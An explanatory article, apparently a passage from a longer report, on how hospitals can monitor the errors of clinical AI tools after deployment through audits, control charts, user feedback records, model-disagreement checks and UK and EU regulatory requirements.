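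The display needs to show the times, because without them a lactate of 3.8 would look like good evidence of sepsis and make a false alert more convincing. Clinicians take such evidence seriously. In the interview study *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a senior doctor said, "If it's a plausible explanation, then obviously I would have to rethink". A warning beside any result more than a few hours old would make outdated evidence easier to spot, and the software could check for newer results before sending the alert.

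None of the experiments described here let people mark a piece of evidence as wrong, so we don't know how often busy nurses would do it. A hospital could test this by giving some wards the list of values and others only a "wrong" button. It would then check a random sample of alerts from both groups and compare how many faulty alerts nurses reported and how often their reports led the team to the cause.

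## Turning feedback into a measure of performance over time

Mayo Clinic's radiology department uses 17 AI algorithms it developed itself, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. Twelve outline or measure structures in scans, such as kidneys, and five process images, for example by removing noise. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team monitors them.

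Software emails technical staff when an algorithm fails or uses too much memory. Every week, the team checks how often each algorithm ran and failed, and whether the scanners, image settings or patients have changed. Once a year, it reviews all the data on each algorithm and asks users for feedback.

Users also give feedback as they work. For four algorithms, radiologists accept an output, reject it or send it to a specialist for correction. For four others, imaging specialists check and correct the outlines before a clinician sees them, and the team stores the corrected versions for three of these four algorithms. Anyone who finds an error can file a ticket and hears back when the team fixes it. For the remaining nine algorithms, tickets and the yearly review are the only formal ways to give feedback.

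The monitoring caught several faults, including two algorithms that had stopped running. One stopped because staff had changed the description attached to a series of MRI images, so the software that distributes scans no longer recognised the series. Users can't click on an output that never appears, though before 2024 radiologists often told the team about missing results.

Another algorithm, which outlines arteries in the head and neck, kept failing. Specialists filed tickets, but each failure looked like a separate problem. When the team compared the failures at the annual review, it found that many came from new CT scanners that produced large images with thin slices. After each failure, specialists had to draw the outline from scratch, which raised the median turnaround from 19 minutes to 44. The team stopped sending most of these images to the algorithm and developed a new model.

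User responses could also mislead. A sudden peak in responses to one algorithm came largely from a new user who wanted the results of a different algorithm and had clicked on the wrong ones.

Cook and colleagues don't report how much money or staff time the monitoring takes, so other hospitals can't judge from the paper whether they have the resources for it. They also don't report how often the outputs were wrong. Most of the faults they describe concern whether an algorithm ran, but an algorithm can run on every scan and still make more errors than it did a year ago.

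### What to store with each output

The team could explain the failures because it had stored the image settings for each scan. More generally, *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) says that recording inputs, outputs and errors with synchronised times lets researchers reconstruct what an algorithm did. A feedback record also needs to include what the user saw and did.

| Field | What it makes possible |
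|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Comparing error rates before and after an update |
| Inputs, with their source and time | Finding other outputs that the same fault affected |
| Output, with any score or certainty | Checking the output later against a reference standard |
| Evidence shown on the screen | Judging whether the user could have spotted the error |
| User's judgement, including "no response" and "never opened" | Estimating how many errors users notice and report |
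| Reason | Telling a wrong finding from a wrong location or a late result |
| Correction | Measuring how far off the output was and which findings the AI confuses |
| Later outcome, such as a biopsy | Finding errors that both the AI and the user made |

The model version matters because an update can change outputs abruptly. The Royal College of Radiologists describes a hospital that compared the old and new versions of lung nodule measurement software on the same scans. The versions disagreed about the number of nodules in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, the measured sizes differed enough to change the follow-up.

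The system has to record every output, not only those that users respond to. Otherwise, nobody can calculate what share of outputs users reported or draw a fair sample of the ones they didn't.

Hospitals also have to keep the records long enough. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitoring platform at two National Health Service (NHS) trusts in the UK. The platform deleted its raw data after 30 days, and the researchers tried to extract one trust's data after that, so two of their three analyses cover only the other trust. A cancer that both the AI and the radiologist missed may not be discovered for a year or more, long after a 30-day record has been deleted.

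### How large an audit has to be

A team can audit a random sample of outputs every month and plot the error rate on a control chart. Chance alone would rarely push the rate outside the chart's limits. Voluntary reports can't replace the audit because they leave out an unknown number of errors.

Suppose a system has long been wrong in 5% of its outputs, and an expert audits 200 a month. The expert will find ten errors a month on average, but the number will vary by chance. The standard error of the monthly error rate, which measures this variation, is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 200), or about 1.5 percentage points. A common choice is to set the upper limit three standard errors above the usual rate, which here is about 9.6%. Twenty or more errors in a month would exceed that limit, which should happen only about once in 30 years if the system hasn't changed.

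If the true error rate doubles to 10%, the expert will find an average of 20 errors a month, so the chart will cross the limit in only about half of months. The chance of detecting such a change depends heavily on the size of the audit.

| Outputs audited each month | Upper limit | Chance of crossing it in any month after the error rate doubles | Time until a 90% chance of at least one alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
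| 50 | 14.2% | 12% | About 18 months |
| 200 | 9.6% | 53% | About 3 months |
| 800 | 7.3% | Over 99% | 1 month |

At a hypothetical five minutes per output, these audits would take about four, 17 and 67 hours a month. Most departments could probably review 50 outputs a month but not 800. A department that reviews 50 could miss a doubling of errors for more than a year.

Some tools don't produce enough outputs for a monthly audit. Three of Mayo's algorithms run only three or four times a week, so even a team that checked every output would need about a year to collect 200.

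Smaller changes are even harder to detect. If the error rate rises from 5% to 7%, a monthly audit of 200 outputs will cross the limit only about once in 14 months. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, helps by adding up the differences between the actual and expected number of errors. Suppose the expert finds 14, 16, 15 and 16 errors in four successive months. No month reaches 20, but together they contain 21 more errors than expected. That excess is more than three standard errors for 800 outputs, or about 18 errors, which is a good reason to investigate. Checking a running total every month creates more chances for a false alarm, so the limits for a CUSUM need to allow for this. Luis and colleagues set theirs by simulating thousands of sequences in which nothing had changed.

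The sample has to include outputs where the AI found nothing. In the Royal College of Radiologists' simple audit for software that detects a collapsed lung, staff review only the X-rays that the AI flagged. This shows how many of the flags were right, but not which collapsed lungs the AI missed. The college's more detailed version adds a comparison with radiologists' reports, like the one hospitals use for pulmonary embolism, and it also can't detect errors that the AI and the radiologist both made.

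Auditors make mistakes as well. If an auditor catches every real error but also marks 2% of correct outputs as wrong, a true error rate of 5% will be measured as almost 7%. In Moscow, the AI's monthly scores fell when a new expert took over the review. Having the new auditor review some of the previous auditor's cases again would show how much of such a change comes from the auditor.

### Using the audit to calibrate reports

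An audit can also show what share of errors users report. After a year of auditing 200 outputs a month, the expert in the example has checked 2,400 outputs and found 120 errors. The team looks these up in the feedback records and finds that users had reported seven of them, or about 6%.

If the records also include users' decisions, the team can separate the noticing rate from the reporting rate. For example, if users departed from the AI's output in 72 of the 120 cases, they probably noticed about 60% of the errors and reported about 10% of those they noticed. The other 48 errors may have reached patients, so the team should review those first.

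The team can now estimate the total number of errors from the reports. Suppose the system produces 60,000 outputs a year, and users send 175 reports that an expert confirms. If these are 6% of all errors, there were about 3,000. But the 6% is based on only seven reports, and the true share could easily be from 3% to 12%, or about 1,500 to 6,000 errors. The audit alone gives a better estimate of about 2,500 to 3,600.

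User reports can reveal a rise in errors sooner than the audit because they can come from any of the 60,000 outputs. In this example, the team confirms about 15 reports a month, and a control chart would set the upper limit at about 27. If errors doubled and users kept reporting the same share, the team would confirm about 30 reports a month, and the count would exceed the limit in about seven months out of ten. That is a better detection rate than the audit of 200 outputs provides, and the reports may include reasons that point to the cause. A sensible team would treat a jump in reports as a prompt for an extra audit to check whether errors had increased.

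Seven reports are also too few to estimate separate reporting rates for false alarms and missed findings. If users report 10% of false alarms but only 1% of missed findings, a team that applies the 6% rate to both will overestimate false alarms and badly underestimate missed findings.

Small groups of patients present a similar problem. If one patient in ten is a child, the year's audit will include about 240 children and, at the usual rate, 12 errors. The true error rate for children could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%. The team could instead audit 100 adults and 100 children each month, and give the adult error rate nine times as much weight when calculating the overall rate. This makes the overall rate somewhat less precise, but the team is much more likely to notice if the system works badly for children.

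### When users change too

Calibration works only while users report errors as they did during the audit. Recalibrating every year would detect a change in reporting very slowly. To have a good chance of detecting a fall from 6% to 3% in the share of errors that users report, the team would need about 750 audited errors from before the change and 750 from after it. At 120 errors a year, each set would take more than six years to collect.

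The share of errors that users override is much easier to track because it is larger. To detect a fall from 60% to 40%, the team would need only about 100 audited errors from each period, or ten months of auditing before the change and ten after. Such a fall would also be more worrying than a fall in reports, because users would be correcting fewer errors.

Luis and colleagues looked for changes in users' behaviour without an audit. At each of two trusts, four readers reviewed 180 old chest X-rays with an AI's findings, in ten sessions over three months. They accepted or rejected the AI's output, choosing a reason from a short list when they rejected it. The readers' agreement with the AI stayed at about 72% at one trust and rose from roughly 71% to 83% at the other.

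According to the paper's abstract, the rise suggests automation bias, but the results section acknowledges that the readers may have learned when to trust the AI. No individual reader's agreement crossed the control limits, and some sessions may have had easier X-rays than others. An expert panel could have resolved much of this uncertainty by labelling the 180 X-rays at the second trust. Several of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, which makes the platform.

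The Royal College of Radiologists says that a department looking only for changes over time may not need to establish the right answer in every case, as long as it always uses the same method. This is reasonable if the AI or the patients change, but less safe if the radiologists do, because the disagreement rate also falls if they defer more to the AI.

### Comparing one note in twenty

Doctors rarely comment on the notes AI drafts for them, as the San Francisco figures showed. *Beyond Time Saved* (Ekstrom, 2026) proposes that doctors write or dictate a brief note of their own for about one consultation in 20, before seeing the AI's draft. Comparing the two notes could reveal details the AI regularly leaves out, such as a patient's home circumstances or what the patient believes is causing the illness.

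A doctor with 20 patients a day would write one extra note a day. In return, the hospital would get a record that the AI hadn't influenced, including evidence of omissions, which are easy to overlook in a fluent draft.

Ekstrom intends the comparison mainly to keep doctors aware of how their tools perform. A hospital would need stricter rules to calculate an error rate from it. Software should choose the consultations at random and only after they have ended, so that doctors can't pick easy ones or listen more carefully because they expect a test.

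Someone would also have to judge the differences, because the doctor's note isn't a reference standard. Suppose the doctor's note says the patient lives alone, which the AI left out, while the AI's draft mentions a reaction to penicillin that the doctor forgot. Counting every difference as an AI error would wrongly include the doctor's omission. A transcript of the consultation could show whether each detail came up.

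One doctor with 400 consultations a month would produce only 20 comparisons, so the hospital would have to combine results from about ten doctors to match the audit of 200 outputs. For small practices, Ekstrom suggests that specialty societies collect anonymised notes from many members and have trained reviewers assess them.

Ekstrom also recommends checking the AI's notes after difficult consultations, such as those where a patient learns of a serious diagnosis. This is worthwhile for the patients, but a hospital should leave these notes out of the error rate because they aren't a random sample. Nobody has tested the one-in-20 proposal, and doctors who use AI to save time may soon stop writing the extra notes.

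### Monitoring without users

Some monitoring needs neither user feedback nor an expert to supply the right answers. The simplest method is to track how often the AI flags something. The Royal College of Radiologists describes a breast screening site that upgraded its mammography software. The AI then recommended recalling nearly half the women for further tests, three times as many as before. The upgrade had changed the contrast and processing of the images, and the recall rate returned to normal once the team adjusted the AI's threshold.

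A steady flag rate is weak evidence that the AI is still performing well. If the AI misses 20 more cancers and raises 20 more false alarms, the rate won't change. The rate can also rise because more patients are ill. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* for testing separately whether the data have changed and whether the AI's performance has worsened.

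Luis and colleagues' platform also tracked the AI's inputs and outputs. At the trust whose data survived, it marked 78 of 898 X-rays as unusual, mostly because of poor positioning, implants or other visible problems with the image. It also raised alarms about four findings that one of the two AI products had begun to report either more often or less often. The researchers ran many charts without adjusting for how many they ran, so some of these alarms may be due to chance.

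Another approach is to compare the AI with other models. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) trained five models to look for bleeding in the brain and compared them with a commercial product on 2,919 head scans. The method does not require access to the product's internal workings, which vendors usually keep secret.

| | Product right | Product wrong |
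|---|---|---|
| All five models agreed with it | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one model disagreed | 848 | 454 |

The product was wrong on 35% of scans when at least one of the five models disagreed with it, but on only 9% when all five agreed. An expert would therefore find errors much faster by reviewing the disagreements than by reviewing scans at random. But all five models agreed with the product on 138 of its 592 errors, or 23%. Many of these scans showed very faint bleeds or something that closely resembled a bleed. If a new scanner made faint bleeds harder to see, the product and the five models could all get worse together without disagreeing more often.

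The drawbacks of warnings can also outweigh their benefits when bleeds are rare. Fang and colleagues estimated what would happen if 5% of patients had a bleed and the product reported none. False warnings would affect 1.4% of cases, while accuracy would improve by only about 0.4%.

The method doesn't need correct answers once it is running, but the researchers used 18,370 labelled scans to train the five models. Fewer scans might be enough, since the paper reports that the benefit began to level off at about 10,000. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief on the same work, puts that point at about a quarter of the full set. The brief also reports that the method's performance varied by sex, age and race. The researchers suggest tracking the models' agreement over time to detect drift, but they haven't tested this.

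A hospital could combine the two approaches by auditing a random sample to estimate the error rate and a separate sample of disagreements to find more errors. It should calculate the rate from the random sample alone, because errors will be far more common among the disagreements.

### What regulators and professional bodies ask for

In its March 2026 guidance, the Royal College of Radiologists asks each UK department to put a named person in charge of monitoring and to keep an inventory of its AI tools, including the current version of each. UK regulations already require such an inventory for software that helps interpret scans made with ionising radiation, such as X-rays.

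Departments should then monitor whether staff use the AI as intended, whether it processes the right scans promptly and whether its findings are accurate. The college recommends regularly auditing accuracy against pathology results or the patient's final outcome where possible, and otherwise against the radiologist's report or follow-up scans. It also recommends tracking disagreements between radiologists and the AI, taking extra care after updates, and reporting to the UK regulator any incident that harmed or nearly harmed a patient. Before relying on a supplier's feedback button, a department can use the college's list of questions, which includes how users report errors and how the supplier investigates them.

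The college leaves the size of audits and the thresholds for action to each department. For example, it says a rise in disagreements from 3% to 8% over two successive audits could prompt a review. How well that threshold works depends on the size of the audits. With 200 X-rays in each, disagreements would rise from six to 16, which chance would seldom produce, but with 50 in each, they would rise from one or two to four, which could easily be chance.

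In the European Union, the main duty falls on the companies that provide AI systems. The current text of the AI Act's *Article 72*, published by the AI Act Service Desk, requires providers of systems the Act classes as high-risk to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on how these systems perform throughout their lifetime, including data that hospitals and other users may supply. Providers must also have a written monitoring plan. If other EU product laws already require them to monitor a product, they can build the new requirements into their existing monitoring system.

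According to Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, Article 72 has applied since 2 August 2026 to high-risk systems covered by the product laws in Section A of the Act's first annex. In the original Act, these included the laws on medical devices. But amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed other duties for high-risk systems, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains. The National Law Review gives the new date as 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system.

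Article 72 requires providers to collect data that show whether a system still meets the Act's technical requirements, but those requirements are among the postponed duties. Providers can still start measuring error rates now, and they will need figures from before any later change for comparison.

Article 72 doesn't specify how much data is enough, or whether a provider has to audit outputs that nobody complained about. A provider that only waits for users to click a button would struggle to argue that it collects data "actively and systematically". The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan, which may make the requirement more specific.
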